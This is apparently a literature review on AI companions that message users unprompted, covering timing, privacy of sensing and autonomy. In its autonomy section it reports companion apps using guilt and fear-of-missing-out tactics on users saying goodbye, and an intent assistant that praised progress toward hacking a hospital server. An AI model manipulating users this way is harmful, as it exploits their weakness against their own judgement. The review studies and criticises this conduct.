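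One plausible reason for the fading is that people get bored of the same few sentences. A language model can write a new message every day, using what the person has just said. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tested such messages for 28 days in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*. Each day, participants described their mood, their confidence and what had been going on, and then received a message encouraging them to exercise. The researchers randomised whether each day's message came from a fixed template or was written by GPT-4 Turbo. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took an active part, and they rated 941 messages.

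On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the model's messages between 3.8 and 3.9 on average, and the templates between 2.6 and 2.8. In one template condition, an algorithm learned from earlier ratings which type of message to send, but this scored only slightly higher than picking a type at random (2.76 against 2.62). The wording seems to have mattered more than the type selection. It is unclear how much of the wording's effect came from personalisation, because the templates were also much shorter, and people may have preferred fuller messages. Messages about the benefits of exercise averaged 3.74, compared with 2.93 for messages about the drawbacks of inactivity.

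Ratings of how much people liked the messages fell slightly over the study, by about a quarter of a point in four weeks, which is less than the walking trials might suggest. Song and colleagues did not report step counts, and there were no days without a message, so their trial cannot show whether model-written messages get people to walk more or whether such an effect would last. Only 28 people completed matching questionnaires about their motivation before and after the study. They reported less guilt about skipping exercise, and also agreed more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and the final questionnaire fell in an exam month.

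### Small average benefits for mental health

*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) is the best summary of the effects on wellbeing. It is a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 23 studies published between 2018 and May 2025, with 2,563 participants in total. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of the treated and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

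The average was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the treated group would be doing better than a random person from the comparison group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect on symptoms of depression and anxiety was 0.21. For psychological wellbeing, meaning positive feelings and functioning well, it was 0.03 and could have been zero. The difference between those two results was not statistically significant, so it is too early to conclude that such programmes relieve distress but cannot make people happier. Von Lützow and colleagues rated the certainty of the overall result as low.

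Another meta-analysis, *Positive changes in daily life* (Tomczyk and Ewert, 2025), had slightly more hopeful results. It covered phone programmes based on positive psychology, which aims to build wellbeing directly. It found an effect of 0.29 on positive feelings right after the programmes (six studies, p = 0.05) and 0.21 on wellbeing at a later follow-up (five studies, p = 0.13).

Von Lützow and colleagues also report some much larger effects, which are easy to misread because they compare treated people with their own scores at the start rather than with a comparison group. These effects are 0.92 one month after the programmes ended and 0.45 after three to six months, and von Lützow and colleagues conclude from them that the benefits last. By the same method, even the ComPeer students who received no unprompted messages would appear to improve by about 1.6 standard deviations in a week.

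It is also hard to tell how much of the 0.15 comes from contacting people at the right moment. The idea behind just-in-time support, according to *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life*, is that diaries and wearables can identify when help is most needed and most effective. Only eight of the 23 programmes adapted to the person's current state in this way, while the others used fixed times or simple triggers. About half of the 23 delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, an established talking treatment that might help at any time. The comparison groups were on a waiting list, received their usual care or used some other programme, so the average measures the effect of whole programmes rather than of unprompted messages alone.

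### The trial nobody seems to have run

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to randomise whether a companion writes first. The closest is a 21-day experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which participants either chatted daily with Replika or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), using Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships among the 183 participants. But because the researchers randomised whether people used a companion, the result doesn't isolate the effect of unprompted messages, which could still help some people and bother others.

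The 2024 ComPeer study varied who writes first, but it had far too few people to detect a realistic effect on stress. With 12 students in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more. That is eight times the average effect of 0.15 in von Lützow and colleagues' meta-analysis. To detect an effect of that average size with the same reliability, a trial would need roughly 700 people in each group. A company with millions of users could run a trial of that size much more easily than a university laboratory could.

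Short-term effects would be easier to study, and ComPeer already has most of what is needed. It sends each planned message with a known probability, much as a micro-randomised trial does. Liu and colleagues used this random draw to limit the number of messages, but a researcher could also use it to compare how students felt in the hours after a message was sent with how they felt after an equally important one was randomly withheld.

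## When contact becomes intrusive

A message that helps people on average can still be unwelcome to the person who receives it, either because it interrupts them or because it reveals that the system has been monitoring them. Messages interrupt when they arrive at a bad moment, come too often, or concern something the person doesn't care about.

A student leaving the laboratory at nine in the evening might get the message "You just left the lab. Long day?" The timing is good, because the student has finished work and faces a dull walk home. One student might be pleased that something noticed the late finish. Another might wonder how long the phone has been tracking visits to the lab, what else it has recorded and who can see the record. By contrast, a "How is your day going?" sent on a fixed schedule could interrupt an exam, but it gives no sign that the phone is tracking the student.

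The two also came apart in the five-student pilot, where some of the people who liked the app's company still disliked its monitoring.

Better sensing should reduce bad interruptions, but it requires collecting more data, and accurate messages reveal to users that they are being observed. A running tip that arrives while someone is on a bus is irritating, but it also shows how little the phone has detected about their situation. A message correctly timed for the end of a bad day is harder to dismiss. A designer who works only on timing can therefore make interruptions rarer but observation more troubling.

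### A rule for when to interrupt

The basic logic of interruption is much older than language-model companions. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) is about interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the next step. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

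Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the software acts or does nothing, and the person either wants the help or doesn't. For a companion, these four values reduce to two quantities. B is how much better off a person is with a wanted message than with silence, and C is how much worse off they are with an unwanted message than with silence. If p is the probability that they want the message, then:

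expected gain from sending = p × B − (1 − p) × C

The gain is positive only when:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a welcome check-in is worth 2 points to the person and an unwelcome one takes away 3. The companion should then send a check-in only if the probability that it will be welcome is above 3 / (2 + 3), or 0.6. At 0.7, sending gains 1.4 points and loses 0.9 on average, a net gain of 0.5. At 0.5, it gains 1 and loses 1.5, so the companion should stay silent.

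This standard is hard for the prediction systems described earlier to meet. In the earlier example where people were available at 300 of 1,000 moments, 52% of the messages were well timed. With these values, they would have been better off receiving no messages.

LookOut could also ask whether the person wanted help, which it did at middling probabilities. If nobody answered, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Asking is less useful for a companion because the question itself interrupts the person. The red check mark that LookOut could show on its icon in manual mode would suit a companion better. It appeared whenever LookOut would otherwise have acted, and the person could look at the suggestion or ignore it. At 1:30 in the morning, a companion could mark its icon in the same way without making a sound. A wrong guess would then cause almost no disturbance,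 but the benefit would also shrink because many people would never notice the mark.

### What the rule leaves out

Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, but annoyance builds up. The fifth unwanted message of the day is probably worse than the first, and it may lead the person to mute the app and miss later messages they would have liked. ComPeer's first testers reported this kind of fatigue, which a fixed penalty per message doesn't account for.

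The result also depends on who sets B. Horvitz uses B to mean value to the user, but a company that wants people to return to its app might count every reply as a benefit, and the same formula would then lead to far more messages. Both calculations would look equally careful, so a claim that a companion "only writes when the expected benefit exceeds the cost" is not very informative until the company explains what it counted as a benefit.

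A message that reveals monitoring may bother the person even when they wanted to hear from the companion. Horvitz's formula has no separate term for this, but one is easy to add. If R is how much the revelation bothers the person, whether or not the message is welcome, the bar becomes (C + R) / (B + C). The table uses only invented values to show how much the answer depends on these choices.

| Assumption | B | C | R | Probability needed |
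|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Fifth message of the day, when an unwanted one costs more | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.78 |
| The company counts replies as a benefit | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The message reveals monitoring that bothers the person a little | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The message reveals monitoring that bothers the person more | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the threshold for sending the message is certainty, so no improvement in timing would make it worth sending. This row describes the student who does not want a phone to know about the lab.

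Some people also mind being monitored when no message arrives. This harm is the same whether the companion writes or stays silent, so it doesn't affect the decision to send any single message. Suppose a companion sends four messages in a day, each with an expected benefit of half a point, and the monitoring behind them does 3 points of harm. Each message is worth sending on its own, but the person can expect to end the day a point worse off. Someone therefore has to decide whether the monitoring is worthwhile at all before deciding when to send messages.

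### Being free and being willing

Research on receptivity tries to estimate p. Receptivity is a person's willingness and ability to take in and respond to a message at a given moment. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) distinguishes it from simply being free. According to the paper's review of earlier work, mistimed notifications are a main cause of annoyance and of people abandoning an app, even when the moment looked plausible from the data.

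Whether a message is intrusive also depends on whether the person can act on it. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025), a field study with 70 participants, distinguishes accepting a notification from the feasibility of doing what it suggests. Someone on a crowded bus may happily open a message proposing a breathing exercise but not want to do the exercise there.

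Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that using context to time health messages improved receptivity by up to 40% over random delivery. But their own results suggest that extra sensors can add little. When they added a smartwatch that recorded each participant's heart rate, movement and skin temperature all day, their personal models' score for predicting regretted sessions rose by only 0.8 percentage points. The watch also didn't increase the number of people for whom the predictions were good enough to use.

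### Interrupting people who overuse their phones

Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran one of the more careful tests of timing in *Time2Stop*. They recruited young Android users who scored high on a smartphone addiction questionnaire, and the participants chose which of their apps the system would monitor. The system checked for overuse whenever someone opened a monitored app and every five minutes after that. If it classified the use as overuse, it covered the screen, and the person had to either leave the app or type 12 random digits to continue.

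The study lasted eight weeks, but only the last four included interruptions. In the first two, participants reported whether they were overusing their phones, which gave the models something to learn from. A week's break and a week of ordinary use followed. During the final four weeks, each participant rotated daily among four versions:

- Random timing interrupted people at a rate based on how often they had reported overuse.
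- A fixed model used what it had learned in the first two weeks, mostly from that person's own data.
- An adaptive model retrained every night on the person's feedback.
- The full Time2Stop system used the same adaptive model and displayed icons for the three kinds of data that had counted most, such as location or app use. A tap brought up more detail.

At each interruption, people could agree or disagree that they shouldn't be using the app at that moment. Orzikulova and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of interruptions people agreed with, and measured receptivity by whether people left the app. Compared with random timing, the fixed model raised accuracy by 17% and receptivity by 19%, while the two adaptive versions together raised them by 56% and 29%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as 25%.

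Adding explanations also made accuracy 54% higher than with the adaptive model alone, even though the same model timed the interruptions. The explanations must therefore have changed how people judged the timing, not the timing itself, perhaps by helping them recognise a habit or by making the system sound more authoritative. A companion that gives a reason for writing could seem better timed than one that doesn't, even if its timing is no better.

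Phone use itself changed less. Time on the monitored apps fell to 93% of its earlier level on days with random timing, 90% on days with the adaptive model and no explanations, and 92% on days with explanations. Differences that small could easily be chance. So better timing made interruptions more acceptable and more effective when they appeared, but had little measurable effect on phone use over the whole day.

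The 71 people in the analysis were interrupted 47,939 times in four weeks, or about 24 times a day each. That is roughly ten times as many interruptions as the final version of ComPeer sent. But people probably find it easier to tolerate an obstacle in front of an app they have chosen to restrict than a companion asking for a conversation, so their patience may not extend to companions.

In *Scrolling in the Deep*, Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025) showed 72 people a suggestion to take a break after 15 minutes of uninterrupted scrolling. Sleepy people resented the suggestion less, but they did not stop scrolling. People in a low mood at home were slower to stop. These results complicate the case for context, because a lack of annoyance does not show that a message worked. A late-night companion is likely to message many people in these conditions.

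A year later, *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of interruption among 104 people: a pop-up, a picture that gradually became harder to see and a vibration that gradually grew stronger. Where people were, what they were doing and how they felt made little difference to how well each kind worked, but impulsivity mattered more. Less impulsive people rated all three about the same, while highly impulsive people did best with the plain pop-up. The study did not test whether a companion can predict a good moment to interrupt. Still, if lasting traits explain much of how people respond, a short questionnaire during setup might replace some of the continuous sensing.

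### Help from a pair of glasses

Time2Stop could only interrupt people who were already using their phones. ProAgent, an assistant for augmented-reality glasses, covers the rest of the day with practical help such as train times and price comparisons. For *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 20 volunteers record 92 hours of video, sound, movement and location in five cities, then mark when they would have liked help. The acceptable period lasted only 2.8 minutes on average. Practical information such as bus times quickly goes out of date, but a message about a bad day can presumably wait longer.

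ProAgent uses two checks to hold back messages it has already composed. One compares successive video frames to see whether the wearer is looking at something or just walking past it. The other blocks messages that closely resemble a recent one. Without these checks, the number of reminders nearly doubled, while the overall score for finding the right moments hardly changed. About half of the messages sent without the checks were therefore dispensable.

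None of the 20 volunteers said ProAgent felt intrusive or unnecessarily interruptive; 15 said it did not and five were neutral. With so few people, that result is compatible with up to 17% of users finding it intrusive (exact 95% confidence interval). The question also combined the two kinds of intrusion, so someone who liked the timing but disliked the camera had no clear way to answer.

In their comments, people said they liked concrete facts, such as when the next train would arrive. Several disliked how the competing systems tended to ask whether they needed help, and some thought price comparisons felt promotional. The dislike of vague offers is a problem for a companion, which would naturally open with "How are you feeling?" Vagueness may matter less there, since nobody expects a companion to answer that question for them, but the person still has to supply most of the conversation.

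### Why volunteers may be too forgiving

ProAgent's volunteers seem to have judged its messages afterwards, using sensor data from their own recorded days. A reminder that seemed reasonable on review could have been maddening if it had arrived during a conversation. Nine out of ten volunteers had never used a proactive assistant, let alone lived with one for months.

Selection is a more general problem, because people who hate being monitored are unlikely to join a study that monitors them. Suppose 40% of the public would find a companion's sensing intrusive, and a quarter of them would agree to take part, compared with half of everyone else. Only 25% of the volunteers would then find it intrusive, so the study would understate the public's objection even if it measured the volunteers' views perfectly.

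Of the 127 people who attended Time2Stop's introductory session, 49 left before the end. Three cited privacy and one cited battery drain. Most of the others gave personal reasons or technical trouble, so the 49 should not all be counted as objectors. The final ratings exclude all of them, along with seven other people whose data were too patchy. Those who stayed could earn up to $50, which may also have made the interruptions easier to bear.

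Who collects the data also matters. University researchers need approval from an ethics board, explain what they will collect and stop when the study ends. A company may keep collecting for years and change its policy. Volunteers who are comfortable with a university study may therefore not be comfortable with a company's data collection.

Studies could instead exaggerate annoyance. Prototypes crash and drain batteries, and participants answer far more questions than ordinary users do. Some people would also get used to sensing that bothered them at first. Even so, the ratings are probably biased towards being favourable, especially about being observed, because the people who object most strongly can decline to take part.

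### What companion apps already collect

The timing studies provide much less evidence about how people react to what a phone infers from their location or app use. Time2Stop's final questionnaire covered timing, effectiveness, trust and overall preference, and none of ProAgent's six questions were about data. The remaining evidence is mostly indirect. Three of the five students in the pilot were uneasy, and three people left Time2Stop over privacy. These results show that some people object, but not how common the objection is or which inferences cause it. People may well feel differently about a phone counting their screen time than about it recognising a visit to a clinic.

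More is known about what companies collect. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) presents a threat model, a structured account of who could be harmed and how. The researchers found 489 apps that advertised AI companionship and worked through 30 of them in December 2025, from signing up to deleting the account.

Only one of the 30 apps, PolyBuzz, asked for the user's location, and its privacy policy listed training its AI as the purpose. But of the 17 sampled apps with privacy labels in Google's Play Store, eight listed approximate location among the data they may collect or share, three listed precise location, and three listed the other apps installed on the phone. Apps can estimate a rough location from an internet address without asking for permission, which may partly explain the difference. Developers write these labels themselves,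 and the labels don't show whether an app uses the data to decide when to send a message.

Eight of the 30 apps asked to track people's activity across other apps and websites. Of the 27 apps whose privacy policies the researchers could find, 19 stated that the company collects conversations with the companion, and nine explicitly allowed their use for training AI models. Three apps declared that they did not encrypt data in transit, which makes the data easier to intercept.

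Brigham and colleagues warn that a leak could expose extremely sensitive material, and that people may confide in a companion without realising where their words go. They point out that human workers may read some conversations. Sensors would add to both risks, because records that are fairly ordinary by themselves can together reveal things the person never typed. A chat about a failing marriage is already sensitive, but a location trail could also show where the person spent the following night, and the app log might show that they opened a dating app at 11:40.

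### Ways to observe less

The most obvious remedy is to process sensor data on the person's own devices. Yang and colleagues report that ProAgent can run without the cloud, and that its model took 3.9 seconds to decide on a small separate computer. For Time2Stop, which sent everyone's data to a central server, Orzikulova and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which phones help train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Both approaches reduce the damage from a leak at the company. But if a model in the cloud writes the message, the phone still has to send it the reason for the message, such as two hours of scrolling after midnight. Processing data locally also doesn't change the message itself, so the student who dislikes "You just left the lab" would still receive it.

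Coarser signals reveal less. Time2Stop's most important features included how long the phone stayed unlocked, the total distance travelled, the balance between moving and staying still, and whether it was night. A phone could reduce each of these to a single number and discard the detailed location data. But coarser signals also lead to more mistakes. A system that already can't distinguish writing to a friend from aimless scrolling will do worse if it can detect only that the screen was on. Coarse information can also be intimate. Many people would not want a stranger to know that they were at home, awake and on the phone since midnight, even without an address or app names.

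ProAgent uses on-demand sensing. Its camera takes a picture once a minute by default, but every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near somewhere like a shop or station, until the model determines that no help is needed. Yang and colleagues designed this mainly to save power. It also reduces the number of pictures, but the motion and location sensors run all the time, and location data reveals a great deal.

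When ProAgent learns from complaints, it can interrupt people less but record more about them. If somebody says they don't want bus times at a particular stop, it can store that preference with the stop's GPS coordinates. This kind of feedback reduced false alarms and should prevent the same unwanted message next time. It also creates a record of places where the person didn't want messages, which could reveal more about them than the bus times did. A snooze button or a cooldown would not need such a record, though it would also block messages the person wanted.

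*Graphing the Everyday* proposes asking people to describe their routines and say when they expect to be willing to hear from a system. A nurse could mark the hour after a late shift as a good time to talk, which a fixed midnight rule would miss. People decide what to disclose, and the resulting message is less likely to surprise them. But routines change, and a description written in September may be wrong by November. It also can't identify the unusual night when a person most needs company, and identifying such nights is the main argument for sensing.

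A companion can also explain why it sent a message. This lets people see monitoring that would otherwise be hidden, and gives them a chance to correct a wrong inference or withdraw a permission. Time2Stop's users were divided about the explanations. The version with explanations was ranked first by 45% of users and third by 19%, compared with 43% and 8% for the same model without them. Some users found that the reasons helped them reflect, while others found them too broad to be useful, since an icon for "location" doesn't show which place mattered or why.

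More detailed explanations would address that complaint, but Orzikulova and colleagues warn that they can reveal sensitive behaviour. For example, "You have been on Instagram for two hours and you slept badly yesterday" is a clear and honest reason for a message at 1:30 in the morning, but it also describes the person's private life and may appear on a lock screen where others in the room can read it.

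## What unprompted contact does to autonomy

People act autonomously when they act on reasons and goals they endorse as their own. A message affects somebody's autonomy if it leads them to act for reasons they would reject, even if it arrives at a convenient moment and reveals nothing embarrassing.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) divides autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence means being able to think through options, form an intention and act on it, and authenticity means recognising one's goals as one's own on reflection. That reflection can be hypothetical, so nurses who scroll for an hour after every late shift act autonomously if they would stand by the habit after thinking it over, even if they never think it over.

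Freedom of choice differs from autonomy because it depends only on which options are open. A message that anyone can dismiss leaves every option open, but it can change which one a tired person takes, and why. A phone that locks at midnight removes an option, but it may serve the autonomy of an owner who asked for the lock.

Control over settings doesn't guarantee autonomy either. A user may be able to switch every permission on or off without knowing what the companion is trying to achieve. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of autonomy. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), people browsing a content feed didn't feel significantly less in control when an AI started the conversation than when they started it themselves (p = 0.51), but an influence they hadn't noticed wouldn't have changed that feeling.

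Privacy concerns who learns what about a person. A program that keeps all its data on the phone could still use that data to make the owner feel guilty, and a leaked location record can humiliate someone without changing their decisions.

### Motivation, pressure and hidden influence

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, treats autonomy as a psychological need, alongside competence and closeness to other people. It also distinguishes motives by how far a person has made them their own. Two people may both put the phone down at 1:30 a.m., one to be rested for a daughter's football match and the other because the companion would sound disappointed if they kept scrolling. A trial that counts only whether people stop scrolling would not distinguish between them.

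Psychological reactance is the urge to reassert a freedom that seems threatened. A person who gets a bedtime reminder from their phone may scroll for another half hour to assert control over when they sleep. Reactance is a sign that someone has noticed the pressure, but its absence doesn't show that there was none, because people can't resent an influence they haven't noticed.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes the alternatives. A nudge, which changes how a choice is presented, may or may not be manipulative. Susser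 and colleagues accept nutrition labels but have doubts about placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because the placement works through a bias that diners don't notice.

They argue that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it damages the person's decision-making whatever the result. They accept that a large enough benefit could justify the harm.

### The argument that these messages threaten autonomy

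The argument against sensor-triggered contact runs as follows:

1. The system chooses when to write.
2. It can choose moments when the person is tired or lonely.
3. People give way more easily at such moments.
4. The person cannot see why the message came.
5. The system can therefore steer them past their own judgement.

There is little dispute that these systems choose when a conversation starts, since they are designed to do so. The exception is when users write the trigger themselves and so choose the moment in advance.

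Some weak moments are easier for a system to detect than others. A clock is enough to find people who are up late. Loneliness is much harder to detect. In the PULSE study, phone data without a current diary entry identified negative feelings only slightly better than guessing. Health researchers want systems that can detect weak moments. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health*, a protocol for a systematic review, describes programmes that could "capitalize on states of vulnerability and opportunity", for example by prompting someone with social anxiety to approach people in a public place. Companies may want this ability too. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements.

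The best evidence that tired people yield comes from an experiment on guessing distances. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate how far apart pairs of European cities were. About half had gone 24 hours without sleep. After each guess, the students saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far they moved:

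weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The sleepless students moved 43% of the way towards the advice, and the rested students 34%. For example, a student who first guessed 400 km and was then advised 500 km would give a final answer of 443 km if sleepless and 434 km if rested. Sleepless students gave a mediocre adviser more weight than rested students did (34% against 22%). The gap was smaller with a good adviser (53% against 47%) and could be chance.

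But somebody scrolling at 1:30 a.m. has seldom been awake for 24 hours, and people care more about their own plans than about the distance from Dublin to Helsinki. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, a review of legal evidence, reports that fatigue makes people more likely to falsely admit wrongdoing under social pressure, although researchers haven't established how much fatigue it takes. The evidence from phones is less worrying. In Meinhardt and colleagues' study of scrolling, sleepy people resented a suggested break less but still didn't stop. Tiredness may make it easier to keep people doing what they are already doing than to get them to change course. If so, a bot could more easily prolong a chat with a tired user than persuade them to go to bed.

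The evidence on loneliness is even thinner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that lonely people are easier to manipulate, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect.

The designer decides whether people can see why a message came. *The New Social Image* (2026), a paper on AI in the workplace, points out that users are more likely to understand a system's reasons when it acts on something they told it. A sensor trigger lacks that advantage, but the companion could add a line such as "You asked me to write after two hours on Instagram." That line would explain the trigger but not necessarily the purpose. A company could truthfully cite the two hours and leave out that it wants more people to open the app this week. Explanations can also persuade. In Time2Stop, they made the same timing seem better.

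The best evidence for the final step, from these abilities to actual steering, comes from a different moment of weakness, when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat with six companion apps and then say goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, the apps responded 37% of the time with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and reactance-based anger explained the increase, not enjoyment. Reactance therefore kept some people talking, although it is often thought to protect people from pressure.

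These apps needed no sensors to time their messages, because they responded to the user's goodbye. The experiments also measured minutes of extra chat, and some participants may not have cared much whether they left. Many could tell what was happening, since the tactics raised people's sense of being manipulated and their intention to quit the app. By Susser and colleagues' strict definition, an influence that people recognise is only attempted manipulation. Still, the result shows that a well-timed emotional message can keep people in a conversation they have just tried to end. No study cited here shows a sensor-triggered companion overriding its users' judgement.

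Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that researchers need this sort of evidence because manipulation doesn't by definition destroy autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people question their habits. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends to train for a triathlon and fully endorses the decision. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated Cordula but left her autonomous.

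The example isn't entirely convincing, since Cordula knows what the app is for and it is unclear whether anything was hidden. But it raises a problem for anyone testing a companion. After six months of messages, users may sincerely endorse what the companion encourages them to do, and the messages may be the reason they endorse it. Researchers would learn more by asking people about their goals before the messages begin and again later, then comparing the answers.

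### The argument that they can support autonomy

Many people already want to use their phones less but don't manage to. In *MyTime*, Hiniker, Hong and colleagues (2016) use the term "lagging resistance" for wanting to quit but not having done so yet.

Suppose someone decides to be asleep by midnight on work nights. They know that at 1:30 a.m. they will want one more video and will regret watching it, so they ask the companion to message them if they are still scrolling then. The message interrupts an impulse they don't endorse and reminds them of their goal, and they remain free to ignore it. It therefore helps them act on their own judgement. Without the message, they would still be influenced by the video app, which selects what they see next and whose owner wants them to keep watching.

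There is good evidence that people's goals and impulses conflict. Ahmed and colleagues found that people regretted social media sessions most when they had stayed longer than they intended. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) suggests, only as a hypothesis, that writers feel freer to reject suggestions they put no effort into requesting. But a suggested sentence in a draft is probably easier to ignore than a companion that asks how you are.

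The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but that the effect of AI companions is more ambiguous because they may also encourage addictive behaviour or emotional dependence.

The argument depends on the person having set the goal. In the five-student pilot, the researchers chose the two-hour threshold and the hours when it applied. A student who enjoyed late nights would have received the same message as one who wanted to stop, but it would have served only the second student's own goal. An activity can also look impulsive without being a lapse. For a parent of small children, an hour of videos after midnight may be the only free time of the day. These cases can look the same in app-use data, so a designer who relies on this argument has to ask people what they want.

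### Starting from what the user intends

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built a Mac assistant that does ask, called the Intent Assistant (INA). A user types an intention, such as "study", and INA asks up to two questions to make it more specific. Every two seconds, a language model compares the intention with a screenshot and the name or address of whatever is open, and gives a distraction score from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or more for four seconds, INA politely asks whether the user wants to return to the task. It repeats the question every 30 seconds until they do, and then praises them.

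In a three-week trial, 22 students and job-seekers used three programs for a week each, in random order. One only logged their activity, another reminded them of their stated intention every 25 minutes, and the third was INA.

| Average result | Logging only | Timed reminder | INA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off task, as judged by a language model | not measured | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Match between activity and intention, self-rated (1 to 5) | not measured | 4.23 | 4.44 |
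| Focus, self-rated (1 to 5) | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| Support for keeping to intentions (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| Freedom from disruption (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

Time off task fell by just under three minutes in an average session of 46 minutes. The same kind of distraction score triggered INA's messages and measured its success, so part of the gain could come from people learning how to keep that score low. People's own ratings also improved, but they correlated only weakly with the model's score (r = −0.20).

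Stating an intention helped on its own. The timed reminder improved focus compared with logging, and 17 of the 22 participants said that typing an intention had helped them during the reminder week. INA was significantly more disruptive than the reminder, while its advantage in perceived support was small enough to be due to chance. Someone who dislikes interruptions might be better off with a daily question about their plans.

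INA also accepts rest as a goal. If the user types "resting while watching YouTube", INA counts a work document as a distraction. But it can also support harmful goals. When Choi and colleagues entered "hacking into a hospital server", INA praised progress towards it and counted a video about ethics as a distraction. A designer who serves users' autonomy still has to consider other people's safety.

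INA has to read the user's screen to act autonomously, which somewhat reduces privacy. One participant found it impressive but "a bit concerning" that INA had recognised a private chat and told them not to get distracted.

### Last month's rule and tonight's resentment

INA's users state an intention shortly before it applies. A companion's user, by contrast, might set a midnight rule in March and find it infuriating in April. Both the rule and the later anger are the user's own, and each argument supports acting on a different one.

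In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) examined how people treat such rules over time, using logs from more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool for spending less time online. People typically began with demanding interventions and then switched to easier ones, but expected to return to stricter ones very soon.

That expectation could reflect a sincere goal they kept failing to meet, or it could have been a comfortable way to avoid admitting they had given it up. Nobody can tell which from the logs. If the companion enforces the rule from March regardless, it may be holding the person to a goal they no longer have. But if it deletes the rule the first time they swear at it, it is useless to someone who wanted help at exactly that moment.

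As a reasonable compromise, the companion could accept the person's refusal for the night and ask about the rule itself the next afternoon, when the person is rested. Asking too often would be tiresome, though.

### The same message, to help or to sell

Suppose a companion writes "Rough evening?" to a user at ten on a Sunday night, when that user tends to feel lonely. A health service might send the message because the user asked for company on Sunday evenings, or a company might send it because lonely users buy more upgrades. The trigger, the words and even the user's relief may be the same in both cases.

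Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements reach people who seem depressed when they are likely to feel worst. They call this manipulative even though a psychiatrist might help. By the same reasoning, the commercial companion is manipulative if it conceals why it chose Sunday evening, and the health service would be too, even with good intentions, if the user didn't know it was tracking their mood.

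A useful test is whether people would still reply if the message included the full reason for sending it, such as "You are usually lonely now, and people who reply at this hour often subscribe." Many would not, which suggests that the unexplained message depends on their not knowing that reason.

Messages from real companions can resemble affection while also bringing customers back. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that messaged first, said they needed the user and asked for reassurance. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI, calls pressure that looks like care "stealth influence" and warns that people don't defend themselves against it because it doesn't feel coercive. But companies can avoid this pressure. Flourish, a wellness app in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, used none of the emotional farewell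 tactics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such manipulation is a design choice that AI companionship doesn't require.

### Rules that somebody else sets

A parent can defend a midnight rule for a 12-year-old by arguing that sleep matters and that the child isn't yet competent to make this decision alone, but not by saying that the child endorsed it. This defence weakens as the child grows up, and it justifies a rule about sleep much more easily than a companion that asks a teenager about their feelings and reports back.

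Susser and colleagues describe how Uber reminded drivers of an earnings goal when they tried to leave the app. The drivers may have wanted the money, but the reminder came just as they had decided to stop, and Uber benefited when they kept driving. A message is therefore not respectful just because it appeals to a goal the person endorses. The person also needs some say in which of their goals the system supports.

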